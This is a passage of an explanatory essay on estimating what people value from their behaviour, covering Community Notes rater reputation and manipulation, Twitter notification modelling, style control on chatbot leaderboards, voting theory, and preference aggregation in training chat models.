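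Peer prediction instead turns her report into a forecast of the other person's rating. If she approves, the forecast is a 78 per cent chance of approval, and if she reports the flaw, it is 62 per cent. The platform pays her using a scoring rule that earns her the most, on average, when the forecast matches what she believes. She believes the chance is 62 per cent, so she should report the flaw. This works only if the other rater is honest. If everyone else approves of every note, the 78 per cent forecast scores better, so she earns more by approving too.

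X adopted something closer to the first scheme. Since September 2022, raters have gained standing when their ratings match a note's eventual status and lost it when they don't, and new contributors need enough standing before they can write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that raters on the smaller side then moved towards the larger one. The smaller side's share of raters fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent, and its members' average distance from a neutral viewpoint fell from 0.52 to 0.41. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between sharing a note's viewpoint and rating it favourably fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

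This could mean that people had become fairer or better at guessing the verdict. Bertani and colleagues found a similar decline in polarisation after X switched to inference, some months before it introduced these rewards, and they suggest that raters were looking beyond their usual allegiances. Alimohammadi and colleagues think raters were conforming strategically, and found that controversial posts received relatively fewer notes after the change. Both studies compare periods in which other things on the platform also changed. If raters are conforming, the system is losing the independent disagreement it depends on, even though its measure of polarisation improves.

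Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest giving more weight to raters whose ratings are consistent after the model accounts for their leniency and viewpoint, even if they often disagree with the majority. In their tests, this predicted unseen ratings better than the method X uses. Goyal and colleagues object to this general approach because a strict partisan is also very consistent. When they scored real raters by how closely the model predicted their ratings, people with more extreme viewpoints tended to get higher scores.

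Their own proposal adds one number for each rater, *ρ*ᵤ, which measures how strongly that person's ratings respond to helpfulness:

*r* = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *ρ*ᵤ × *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

X's model is the special case in which *ρ*ᵤ is 1 for everyone. The new method first removes the part of each rating that leniency and viewpoint explain, then checks whether the remainder tends to be higher for notes that appear helpful based on the rest of the data. Someone who rates at random, or only along party lines, gets a low *ρ*ᵤ and has less influence on later estimates. Goyal and colleagues see the method as building on both older ideas, since it learns reliability from the ratings alone and rewards agreement with other people's judgements after accounting for ideology.

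They tested the new model on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. It needed 26 to 40 per cent fewer ratings than X's model to reach the same accuracy, measured as closeness to each model's own later estimate. A model that settled quickly on a wrong answer would also have done well by this measure. To check for this, they simulated ratings of notes whose helpfulness they had set themselves. When 30 per cent of the raters were bad, its error was about a quarter lower than that of X's model.

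They also simulated attacks in which groups of raters with real histories marked down good notes from the opposing side. The targeted notes' scores moved 8 to 39 per cent less than under X's model, which is an improvement but leaves most of the damage. Goyal and colleagues accept that an attacker could build a good reputation by rating honestly for a while, then use it to sway a few notes, as the teenager did with the documentaries. A large enough group could also shift the helpfulness estimates that the model uses to calculate everyone's reputation.

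### Faking a point of view

X's model gives most credit to agreement between people who usually disagree, and it identifies those people only from their past ratings. A coordinated group could therefore build rating histories that make its members look like opponents, then have them all support the same note. Selvam and colleagues studied this threat using real ratings and simulated attackers, without changing anything on the live site. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes.

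They looked at recent notes with at least ten ratings and asked how many could be pushed over the threshold by fewer than ten more. Up to 10.7 per cent of notes that scored below the median could be, compared with at most 1.0 per cent of the bottom quarter and none of the notes that had scored low enough to count as "not helpful". The weakness mainly affects middling notes that have failed to win broad support.

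By comparison, under the old 84 per cent rule, a note with 50 favourable ratings out of 100 would have needed another 213 favourable ones. So inference does not always increase the number of accounts an attacker needs, but it makes each one harder to prepare, because it needs a convincing history. Someone running a channel with 160,000 followers can quickly find 213 willing people, but most of them will probably appear to be on the same side.

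Selvam and colleagues also found that an unfavourable rating can raise a note's score. With the raters' own values held fixed, the model in effect fits a straight line to a note's ratings, arranged by the raters' viewpoints, and takes the line's height at the neutral point as the note's helpfulness. If all the raters are on one side, the line has to extend beyond them to reach that point. A harsh rating from someone even further out can tilt the line so that it is higher at the neutral point. The score then rises as if the rejection were evidence that people with other viewpoints would like the note more, although none of them has rated it.

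These results concern only the core model, and X has other defences. It looks for groups of accounts that rate suspiciously alike, which are easier to find when attackers reuse the same accounts. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters. This seems wise, because *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that removing the 10,000 most active raters substantially changed which notes the algorithm marked as not helpful. X also requires at least four favourable ratings from each side, but this does little against attackers whose accounts already appear to be on both sides.

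Another possible defence is to describe raters in more detail, so that manipulators have more to fake. Andreou and Sirivianos found that a second scale, which they interpret as trust in institutions, improved predictions of ratings left out of the model's training, while a third added little. Selvam and colleagues worry that extra scales could pick up differences in humour or writing style, in which case the system might reward agreement between people who differ only in sense of humour.

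Their main remedy, which X has adopted, relies on ratings the platform requests, because attackers can't easily choose who is asked. X invites some contributors to rate particular notes, and it now recalculates each note's score using only those ratings. If the new score differs too much from the original, the note stays hidden. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if a platform sampled 1 per cent of users for each note, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts. Waiting for these ratings may delay some accurate notes, and many posts spread mostly in their first few hours.

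Random invitations mean that attackers again need large numbers, because they can expect invitations only in proportion to their share of all raters. Truong and colleagues' lowest figure for suppressing chosen notes was 5 per cent of raters, which would be more than 50,000 in the June 2026 data. Attackers could need fewer in practice, because people with a campaign to win are probably more likely to respond when X invites them.

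## Whether the link between behaviour and preference can be estimated

The film assistant's designer assumed that households wanting documentaries give 60 per cent of comedies a thumbs-up. A company with millions of users would rather estimate such figures from its records. But the records contain only what people did, and behaviour alone fits opposite preferences equally well. The company therefore has to assume what at least one behaviour means before it can learn what the others mean.

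The 2021 Twitter study that scored posts by the probability that users valued them shows in unusual detail how much can be estimated with such an assumption. Twitter has changed a great deal since then, so the numbers are out of date, but the method still has the same difficulties.

### One trusted button

Milli and colleagues studied notifications that Twitter's algorithms chose to send, such as news that several people had liked a post. They treated whether the user valued a notification as a hidden yes-or-no variable that influenced what the user did next, such as clicking, replying, retweeting or watching a video. To link these behaviours to value, they picked an *anchor*, a behaviour whose relationship to value the designer takes as known. Their anchor was pressing a button marked "See less often", which they assumed nobody did for a notification they valued.

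One trusted button can give meaning to everything else because its rate differs from one behaviour to another. Suppose people press it on 4 per cent of the notifications that they click on but don't value. If they press it on 1.4 per cent of all the notifications they click on, then 1.4/4, or 35 per cent, of those had no value to them and 65 per cent did. If they press it on only 0.28 per cent of the clicked notifications that they also replied to, then 7 per cent of those had no value and 93 per cent did. (These rates are invented, but they lead to roughly the study's results.) As an equation:

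*P*(not valued | *b*) = *P*(button | *b*) / *P*(button | not valued, *c*)

Here *b* is everything the user did apart from pressing the button, and *c* is only whether the user saw the notification in the app, clicked on it or opened it from the phone's home screen. The method rests on three assumptions about the anchor:

1. People press the button at different rates on valued and unvalued notifications, whatever else they did. Otherwise its rate would carry no information about value.
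2. Pressing the button does not affect the other behaviours. This is reasonable if it is usually the last thing someone does with a notification, and it is why the bottom of the fraction depends only on *c*.
3. Once someone has pressed the button, it is equally strong evidence whether or not they clicked or opened the notification first. The idea is that people press it only when they are sure.

The company can count the presses in the numerator of the fraction but not those in the denominator, because its records don't show which notifications people didn't value. Milli and colleagues estimated the denominator using two older sets of notifications, one sent at random and one chosen by an algorithm. They guessed that people valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones, and assumed that valuing a notification affected people's behaviour in the same way in both sets.

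These guesses can matter a lot. Suppose people clicked on 4 per cent of the random notifications and 6 per cent of the chosen ones. If none of the random ones had value, people click on 4 per cent of unvalued notifications and 8 per cent of valued ones. With an even prior, a notification that someone clicks on then has a 67 per cent chance of being valued. If people had valued a fifth of the random notifications, the click rates would instead be about 2.7 and 9.3 per cent, and the chance would be 78 per cent.

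The button plays no part in that calculation, so the figure for a click depends mainly on the guesses. The button has more influence on the figures for later behaviours, such as replies. Milli and colleagues call this step a heuristic that needs care. For example, if the algorithm had been built to attract clicks, its notifications would get more clicks for reasons other than their value to users. They also set the overall prior at 0.5, which they note only rescales the results. The choice of prior therefore has little effect on how notifications are ranked, but it can affect whether one is sent at all.

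### Three answers from the same records

The model also needs a structure that specifies which behaviours affect which others. Milli and colleagues compared three structures using three days of Twitter data. The table gives the probability that a user valued a notification, given one behaviour and a starting probability of 0.5.

| Behaviour | Naive model | No link from clicking or opening to the button | Full model |
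|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watching a video | 0 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Reply | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Retweet | 0.680 | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Lingering over 20 seconds | 0.019 | 0.296 | 0.991 |

The naive model assumes that behaviours are related only through value. It ignores, for example, that people can press the button only in the app's notifications tab. It gave impossible negative probabilities for eight of the thirteen behaviours, and the researchers replaced these with zeros. The original figure for a click was −1.19, which means that people pressed the button on clicked notifications about 2.2 times as often as the model would predict if they had valued none of them.

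The second model includes every case where one behaviour strictly requires another, such as having to open a post before replying to it. Even so, it treats most engagement as evidence against value. Users don't have to click on a notification before pressing the button, but they often look at it first to decide, so presses are more common after a click. In the example with invented rates, a model that left this out might use an average rate of 2 per cent where it should use 4. It would then estimate that 70 per cent (1.4/2) of clicked notifications had no value.

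In the full model, which adds the missing links, every behaviour except turning notifications off now counts as evidence of value. The evidence from one behaviour can also depend on another. A long session in the app is good evidence of value if the notification brought the user there from the home screen (0.906), but not if the user clicked it while already in the app (0.641).

With the same records and the same button, the estimated chance that a watched video was valued was 0, 25 or 77 per cent, depending on the model's structure. Milli and colleagues had some independent evidence for the full model, since their data showed that people were more likely to press the button after clicking or opening. But they looked for the missing links because the earlier results seemed wrong, and they judged the full model partly by whether its results seemed right. A wrong structure that ranked the behaviours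 plausibly would have passed that test too. Even in the full model, the probability for turning notifications off was slightly negative before they corrected it, which suggests that the assumptions don't fit perfectly.

The "See less often" button may not mean quite what Milli and colleagues assumed, either. Someone who values news about a friend may press it because the news appears five times a day. Using a different behaviour as the anchor would give "value" a different meaning, and they present this as a choice for the designer. They considered Twitter's "favourite" button but noted that people also used it to bookmark posts or to end conversations.

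### Checking that a measure captures value

Psychologists have long faced the same difficulty in measuring intelligence and depression, which nobody can observe directly either. Milli and colleagues take their standards from a handbook for educational and psychological testing, which lists five kinds of evidence that a measure is *valid*, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to.

| Kind of evidence | Question for a measure of value | Example |
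|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the recorded behaviours cover enough of what people value? | Clicks alone would not |
| Cognitive processes | Do people act for the reasons the model assumes? | Interviews about why people favourite posts |
| Internal structure | Do the behaviours relate to value as expected? | A retweet should count for more than a click |
| Relations with other variables | Does the measure agree with outside evidence? | Surveys about which posts people value |
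| Consequences | What happens when the system uses it? | More complaints would count against it |

The Twitter study tested only internal structure. It did not ask users whether they valued the notifications with high scores, or report whether people were better off when Twitter used those scores. The study therefore shows that this kind of inference is possible and can look sensible, but not that a reply means a 93 per cent chance of value.

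In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta later tried more of these tests on a survey question, which asked users of a video feed how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Eight people thought aloud while answering, and most understood the question as intended. Answers correlated at 0.63 with answers to "Was this video worth your time?" and at 0.58 with answers about whether the video matched people's interests. Likes, comments and other engagement gave little information about the answers.

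Adding the new question to a model that predicted whether users would come back the next day raised its accuracy from 78 to 83 per cent. Adding the question about whether the video was worth their time didn't improve the model. That is good evidence that the new question measures an intention to return, but returning is what the platform wants. A user might return every day to videos that aren't worth the time. If the researchers had tested the questions against how people felt about their month on the platform, a different question might have been the best predictor.

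In a 14-day live test, a ranking system that used predicted answers to the new question raised sessions per user by 0.03 per cent and lowered "not interested" feedback by 2.6 per cent. It moved a video up or down only when the predicted answer was fairly certain. Bakhshi and colleagues accept that two weeks is too short to show whether users benefit in the longer run.

### Removing style from chatbot votes

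The operators of chatbot leaderboards have tried to estimate a different link, between votes and the quality of an answer. On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which one model's chance of beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. In 2024, the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high and Anthropic's Claude models surprisingly low, and the people running the site suspected that voters were responding to style.

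Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the model:

*P*(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁Δ₁ + … + γ₄Δ₄)

The βs are the two models' scores. The Δs are the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists, and each γ measures how strongly one of these differences is associated with winning. The function σ turns the total into a probability. The length difference is divided by the two answers' combined length, so a 20-word gap counts for far more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520.

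Suppose one model beats another in 60 per cent of votes, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and its answers are usually longer. If the extra length multiplies the odds of winning by 1.5, adjusting for it leaves the two models equal. When the site adjusted for such features, of which length mattered most, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

But longer answers may win because they are better. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, a step-by-step explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and more accurate. If that is why the first model wins, the adjustment has removed a real advantage. We can't tell from the votes whether it is, because they would look the same if people liked length for its own sake.

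In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) tested the approach on 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government leaderboard. When they adjusted only for formatting, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 19 per cent higher odds of winning. When they also adjusted for length, vocabulary and sentence structure, the figure fell to 11 per cent. As in the Twitter study, the estimate for one feature depends on which other features the analysis includes. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 AI models by at least ten places in the ranking.

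On the live Compar:IA site, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first. A prior belief that GPT-5.3 is the best model can't be used to test whether this improved the ranking, so Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use votes. The ranking adjusted for formatting matched all seven slightly less well than the raw ranking did, although none of the differences was statistically clear. The correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of what models can do, was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment.

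*RSI Arena* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller leaderboard. The longer answer won 72 per cent of decisive votes, and style control narrowed the spread of scores among ten models from 365 to 208 points. But the scores correlated with the models' progress on benchmarks at 0.73 without style control and 0.72 with it.

These comparisons show that an adjustment can change a ranking a great deal without clearly bringing it closer to quality. They don't prove that style control fails, because benchmarks don't measure everything users want from an answer. An experiment could test this better by showing people the same content with different formatting. Until someone runs one, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

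Some of the results suggest that part of the formatting effect is superficial. In the full model, bold text was associated with 16 per cent higher odds of winning after a single exchange but only 3 per cent after a longer conversation, while the effect of varied vocabulary hardly changed. Perhaps people who read more rely less on appearance. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may differ in other ways.

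Other biases are easier to correct. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in May 2026 voters in one kind of comparison tended to favour the answer on the left. As long as the site assigns sides at random, an answer's position is unrelated to its quality, so Arena's correction removes only bias. Arena also corrected for the advantage models had when a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. This correction is less clear-cut, because such a model might continue the conversation more smoothly, and users might value that.

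Designers have to make this judgement for every feature they add. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) extended style control to emojis and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time. A fast answer benefits someone in a hurry, so speed distorts the vote only if the leaderboard is supposed to rank the text rather than the experience of using the model. The right adjustment can also vary with the task. In August 2025, Arena stopped applying style control by default to its search leaderboard, because style affected votes differently there.

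### Comparing engagement with what people say they want

Platforms can also ask people what they want and compare the answers with what engagement-based ranking gives them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts from each user's ranked feed, and also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Each user then saw these posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

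Users rated posts in the ranked feed slightly higher overall than posts in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the ranked feed's political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's. The ranked feed also contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so time spent was a poor guide to which political posts they wanted.

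The audit then simulated a feed made up of the posts each person had said they wanted most. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out posts from the other political side and posts hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. The simulation chose from only about twenty posts per person, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement, so a larger pool might have given a better result. Still, following stated preferences more closely doesn't guarantee a feed that is good for public debate.

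Companies now use surveys to train their ranking systems. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI model based on user feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen viewers how well a video matched their interests. When Meta's existing rules identified a video as a match, viewers agreed only 48.3 per cent of the time. A model trained on the survey answers, using the main system's predictions of engagement as inputs, raised this to 63.2 per cent. In a live test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.8 per cent and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent.

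*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a seven-day test on another short-video platform, in which watch time, likes and questionnaire satisfaction all improved. Engagement and stated preferences can evidently rise together, so the conflict between them may be limited to certain kinds of content, such as political posts on Twitter. But companies are more likely to launch and publicise changes that raise both. Each system was also trained on the same kind of survey that was later used to help measure its success.

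A survey of this kind serves the same purpose as Twitter's button with less guesswork. The film assistant's designer could ask a random sample of households the next morning whether they would rather have watched a documentary. If 60 per cent of those who said yes had given their comedy a thumbs-up, she could replace her made-up figure with that estimate. The estimate would link the thumbs-up to what people say the next morning, so she would still be assuming that the morning answer is the one that counts. She would also have to allow for households that didn't reply. Meta weights its survey answers to correct for this, but weighting can adjust only for differences the company has recorded.

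Smaller studies have looked at what people choose when they have time to think. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked 20 young American adults to build a news feed for an imaginary person. The participants found their feeds more satisfying than one designed for engagement, and the feeds drew on more reliable sources. But people may like a feed partly because they made it, and choosing for someone else may bring out more high-minded preferences. Kim and colleagues also left out four people whose engagement matched their stated preferences, so the study can't show how often the two differ.

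The benefit of asking people what they want can depend on how a system asks. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people interviewed about what they wanted preferred the resulting feed to a baseline feed 48 per cent of the time, preferred the baseline 29 per cent of the time, and were otherwise neutral. Among people who instead set out their preferences through a structured manual process, 33 per cent preferred their own feed and 28 per cent the baseline, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

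## What a vote count shows when voters want different things

A survey can show what one person wants from their own feed. But a town deciding on a bypass, or a company training one chat model for everybody, has to combine answers from people who may want different things. Political theorists have long argued over what, if anything, the combined count is evidence of.

### Whether there is a common will to find

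Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote in *The Social Contract* (1762) that citizens who vote on a law are giving their opinion on whether it matches the general will, not on whether they like it, and that counting the votes gives the answer. Estlund, in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, explains that for Rousseau the general will is whatever all the citizens' wills have in common. It exists before the vote, and the result can be wrong if people vote for private ends. The general will is in effect a latent preference that all citizens share, and each ballot is a noisy observation of it.

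The political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that voting cannot reveal the will of the people. He was criticising populism, which the Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless* summarises as the claims that government policy should follow the will of the people and that people are free when their wishes are law. One of his reasons was that majority preferences can form a cycle, in which most voters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. The rankings below use films as the options and follow the pattern in *Can Populism Be Defended?* (2006), a review of the dispute.

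| Viewer | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Comedy | Documentary | Thriller |
| Ben | Documentary | Thriller | Comedy |
| Cleo | Thriller | Comedy | Documentary |

Two of the three prefer the comedy to the documentary, two prefer the documentary to the thriller, and two prefer the thriller to the comedy. Whichever film they pick, a majority would rather watch another. If they vote on two films and then vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide which film they watch.

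Reasonable voting rules can also pick different winners from the same ballots. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

C wins under the *Borda count*, which gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C gets 25 points, B 24 and A 20. A wins under instant-runoff voting, which drops the option with the fewest first places and recounts. C has the fewest, with six, so it is dropped, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. B wins under ranked pairs, which breaks the circle by ignoring the narrowest majority, in this case A's over B. Riker concluded that such results are arbitrary, and that elections are useful for removing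 officials but can't show what the people want.

Theorists disagree about how often cycles occur. Gerry Mackie challenged Riker's claim that they are frequent and unavoidable. Ingham (2013) thinks Mackie greatly overstates his case, and finds no solid evidence that discussion before a vote prevents cycles. But Ingham also thinks Riker drew nearly the opposite of the right conclusion from cycles.

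Another reply doesn't depend on how common cycles are. Schwartzberg (2015), in *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges*, traces it to two articles from 1986. Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn argued that a vote can be evidence of a popular will without being what creates it. Joshua Cohen accepted that Riker might have refuted anyone who defines the popular will as whatever majority rule produces, but said that almost no populist holds that view. Cohen's own account has three parts:

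1. There is a standard of correct decisions that doesn't depend on how the vote turns out.
2. Votes express beliefs about which option meets that standard, instead of personal preferences.
3. People adjust their beliefs in the light of what other people believe.

Cohen's account closely matches the use of votes as evidence. His standard was principles of justice, such as equal basic liberties, so a majority could be wrong about it. On this account, a cycle is like conflicting measurements: some voters must have made mistakes, but there may still be a right answer.

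### Sixty votes to forty

The reply works only if voters are judging the same thing. Suppose 100 residents vote 60 to 40 for a bypass. If the vote was meant to settle the question, it binds the town's official even if the residents were judging different things, but what she can learn from it depends on what they were judging.

They might all be judging one fact, such as whether the bypass would reduce road deaths. If each is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others, every vote for the bypass multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and every vote against divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, the odds that the majority is right are

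1.5⁶⁰ / 1.5⁴⁰ = 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300 to 1.

The forty votes against are then almost certainly forty mistakes.

Residents might instead vote for whatever suits them. Then the count shows that sixty want the bypass and forty don't, and nobody has made a mistake. Suppose the bypass benefits each supporter by one point but harms each opponent by three, because it runs past their houses. It then brings 60 points of benefit and 120 of harm. The bypass could therefore be a bad idea overall, even with the same ballots that gave near-certainty before.

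Real votes probably mix judgements with wants. Suppose half the residents have a direct stake in the bypass and vote 40 to 10 for it, while the other half consider only road deaths and vote 30 to 20 against. The total is still 60 to 40 in favour, but the second group's votes give odds of about 58 to 1 that the bypass wouldn't reduce road deaths. Cohen's argument therefore requires people to vote on their judgement of the common good, and we can't tell from the count whether they did.

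Much of the confidence in majorities comes from the *jury theorem*, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In its simplest form, it assumes that one of two options is correct, that each voter has the same better-than-even chance of choosing it, and that voters' errors are independent. The chance that the majority is right then approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, it is about 98 per cent. That figure includes very close votes, so the chance is higher when the vote is known to have split 60–40. According to *Voting in Search of the Public Good*, voters' average accuracy need only be slightly better than chance, if there are enough of them and they don't vote in blocs. But if each of the 101 voters is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

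The philosopher John Rawls rejected the theorem for politics because people discuss issues before they vote, so their votes aren't independent. Schwartzberg reports Estlund's reply that discussion, and even some deference to opinion leaders, need not do harm. Outright copying does do harm. If the 100 residents vote in groups of ten, with each group copying a different newspaper that is right 60 per cent of the time, the vote amounts to six newspapers against four, and the odds that the majority is right fall from 3,300 to 1 to 2.25 to 1.

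The result of a large vote can show that the assumptions are wrong. The town's earlier referendum split 5,200 to 4,800, for which the same formula would have given odds of 1.5⁴⁰⁰ to 1, a number with 71 digits. But if 10,000 people had each independently had a 60 per cent chance of being right, one side should have had about 6,000 votes, give or take a hundred. A result as far outside that range as 5,200 means voters were less accurate, copied one another or wanted different things.

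### Voting rules as estimators

When voters are judging the same fact, statistics can help choose between the rules that produced three different winners from 23 ballots. In 1988, the economist H. Peyton Young returned to Condorcet's assumption that each voter judges any pair of options correctly with the same probability *p*, above one half, and independently of all other judgements. The *maximum-likelihood estimate* is the ranking that, if true, would make the observed ballots most probable. Under Condorcet's assumption, it is the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise judgements. For the 23 ballots, this is B, C, A, which agrees with 39 of the 69 judgements. The next best, C, A, B, agrees with 37.

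Young also showed that the best rule for finding a single winner depends on how accurate the voters are. If *p*, the chance that a voter judges a pair correctly, is only just above one half, the Borda winner is the option most likely to be best. For the 23 ballots, if every ranking is equally probable beforehand, C is most likely to be best when *p* is below about 54 per cent, and B is when *p* is higher. At 60 per cent, B has a 55 per cent chance of being best and C has a 39 per cent chance.

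This answers Riker well when voters are trying to find a fact, because the choice of voting rule then depends on how accurate they are, which people can investigate. It doesn't help Ana, Ben and Cleo, because they may agree completely about what the three films are like and still want to watch different ones.

### One score for many raters

Companies that train chat models on human choices usually treat raters as a jury. The standard method assumes that one true reward function lies behind everyone's choices, as Conitzer and colleagues point out. Companies use the Bradley–Terry model to fit a single score to each response, as the chatbot leaderboard Arena does for whole models.

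Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what this does when raters differ. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions the rater followed. They proved that the fitted scores put responses in the order of their Borda counts. Here, the Borda count of a response *a* is its average chance of beating the responses in the set:

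BC(*a*) = (1/*m*) × Σ *P*(*a* beats *b*), summed over the *m* responses *b*.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that the response that wins more often must have the higher score. At the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate equals its average win rate in the data, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate.

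The theorem assumes that each response's score can be set independently of the others. A real reward model uses the same parameters to score every response, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank one response below another even when every rater preferred the first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Its users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80 per cent of them come from richer families and slightly prefer other content, the information loses most comparisons and the chatbot learns to leave it out. If including it lowered each richer student's satisfaction by 1 point and raised each poorer student's by 20 (invented figures), leaving it out would lower average satisfaction by 3.2 points.

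A method that treats disagreement as error could make this worse. Dawid and Skene's procedure would probably assign the poorer students high error rates and give their choices less weight.

The Borda count has the advantage of favouring responses most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. But its ranking also depends on which responses are in the set. Suppose A beats B in 70 per cent of comparisons and C in 65 per cent, while B beats C in 90 per cent. A has the highest average, at 67.5 per cent, and B has 60. If someone adds a paraphrase of C that raters treat exactly like C, A's average falls to 66.7 per cent and B's rises to 70. B now ranks first, although no rater has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with close neighbours, but someone has to decide which responses count as close.

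Some companies first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, the resulting scores follow Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat in majority votes. With the 23 ballots, each of the three options beats one other, so they all tie.

Raters can also have a reason to misreport what they want, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. C won the Borda count by one point. If two of the nine voters who rank B, C, A pretend to rank C last, C drops to 23 points and B wins with 24.

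Their remedy, *distributional preference learning*, predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and it detected the conflict without being told which was which. When it also marked down responses with widely spread scores, it became much less likely to prefer harmful answers obtained with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. However, a wide spread can come from careless rating as well as from a real conflict, because hidden context includes both.

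### How much average satisfaction comparisons can lose

Even a method designed for raters who differ may be unable to tell which response would satisfy them most on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this can cost. In their model, each user has a utility *u* between 0 and 1 for every response, and picks response *x* over response *y* with probability

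σ(β(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the leaderboard model and β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. With β at 5, someone with the strongest possible preference chooses accordingly 99 per cent of the time, and someone with a preference a tenth as strong does so 62 per cent of the time.

A method's *distortion* is the highest average utility it could have achieved divided by the average it does achieve, for the population where this ratio is worst. A distortion of 1 is perfect. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

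(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible responses, however many users take part. With β at 5 this is about 2.5, so even the best method may deliver only 40 per cent of the possible average.

The proof uses a population like this one. A fifth of users get a utility of 1 from response *a* and 0 from any other. The rest get 0 from *a* and 0.1 from every other response. When *a* is compared with another response, the first group chooses *a* 99.3% of the time and the rest choose it 37.8% of the time, so *a* wins almost exactly half of its comparisons (0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378). The other responses tie with one another, so the records look as if no user had a preference. Yet *a* has an average utility of 0.20, and each of the others has 0.08.

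The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the probability of a vote only about four times as far from 50 per cent, so about four times as many mild opponents cancel it out. If that probability rose in a straight line with the strength of preference, the comparisons would show which response had the highest average strength of preference.

Some noise in people's choices is therefore useful. People often pick the response they like less when their preference is weak, but rarely when it is strong, so the noise carries information about how strongly they feel. As β rises and choices become more reliable, this information disappears and the guarantee gets worse.

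*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the best possible distortion. It searches for a mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons, rather than fitting a single score. Given the household's circular preferences, it would choose each of the three films a third of the time.

Standard training does less well. If it can move the model to any response, it picks the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues put that winner's distortion between roughly β, when β is large, and the square of the best possible figure. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, February 2026) lowered the upper limit to twice the best possible figure, for both Borda and Copeland and for any number of options. When β is 10, the limit falls from 25 to 10. Counting only first choices can be much worse, because similar options split their supporters' votes.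 With enough options, its distortion grows exponentially with β.

In practice, companies limit how far training can move a model from its starting behaviour. Gölz and colleagues proved that standard training's distortion can also grow exponentially under this limit. The table gives an example like theirs, with β at 5.

| Response | Utility to 3% of users | Utility to 97% of users | Average utility | Win rate against *c* |
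|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 3.2% |
| *b* | 1 | 0 | 0.03 | 3.6% |
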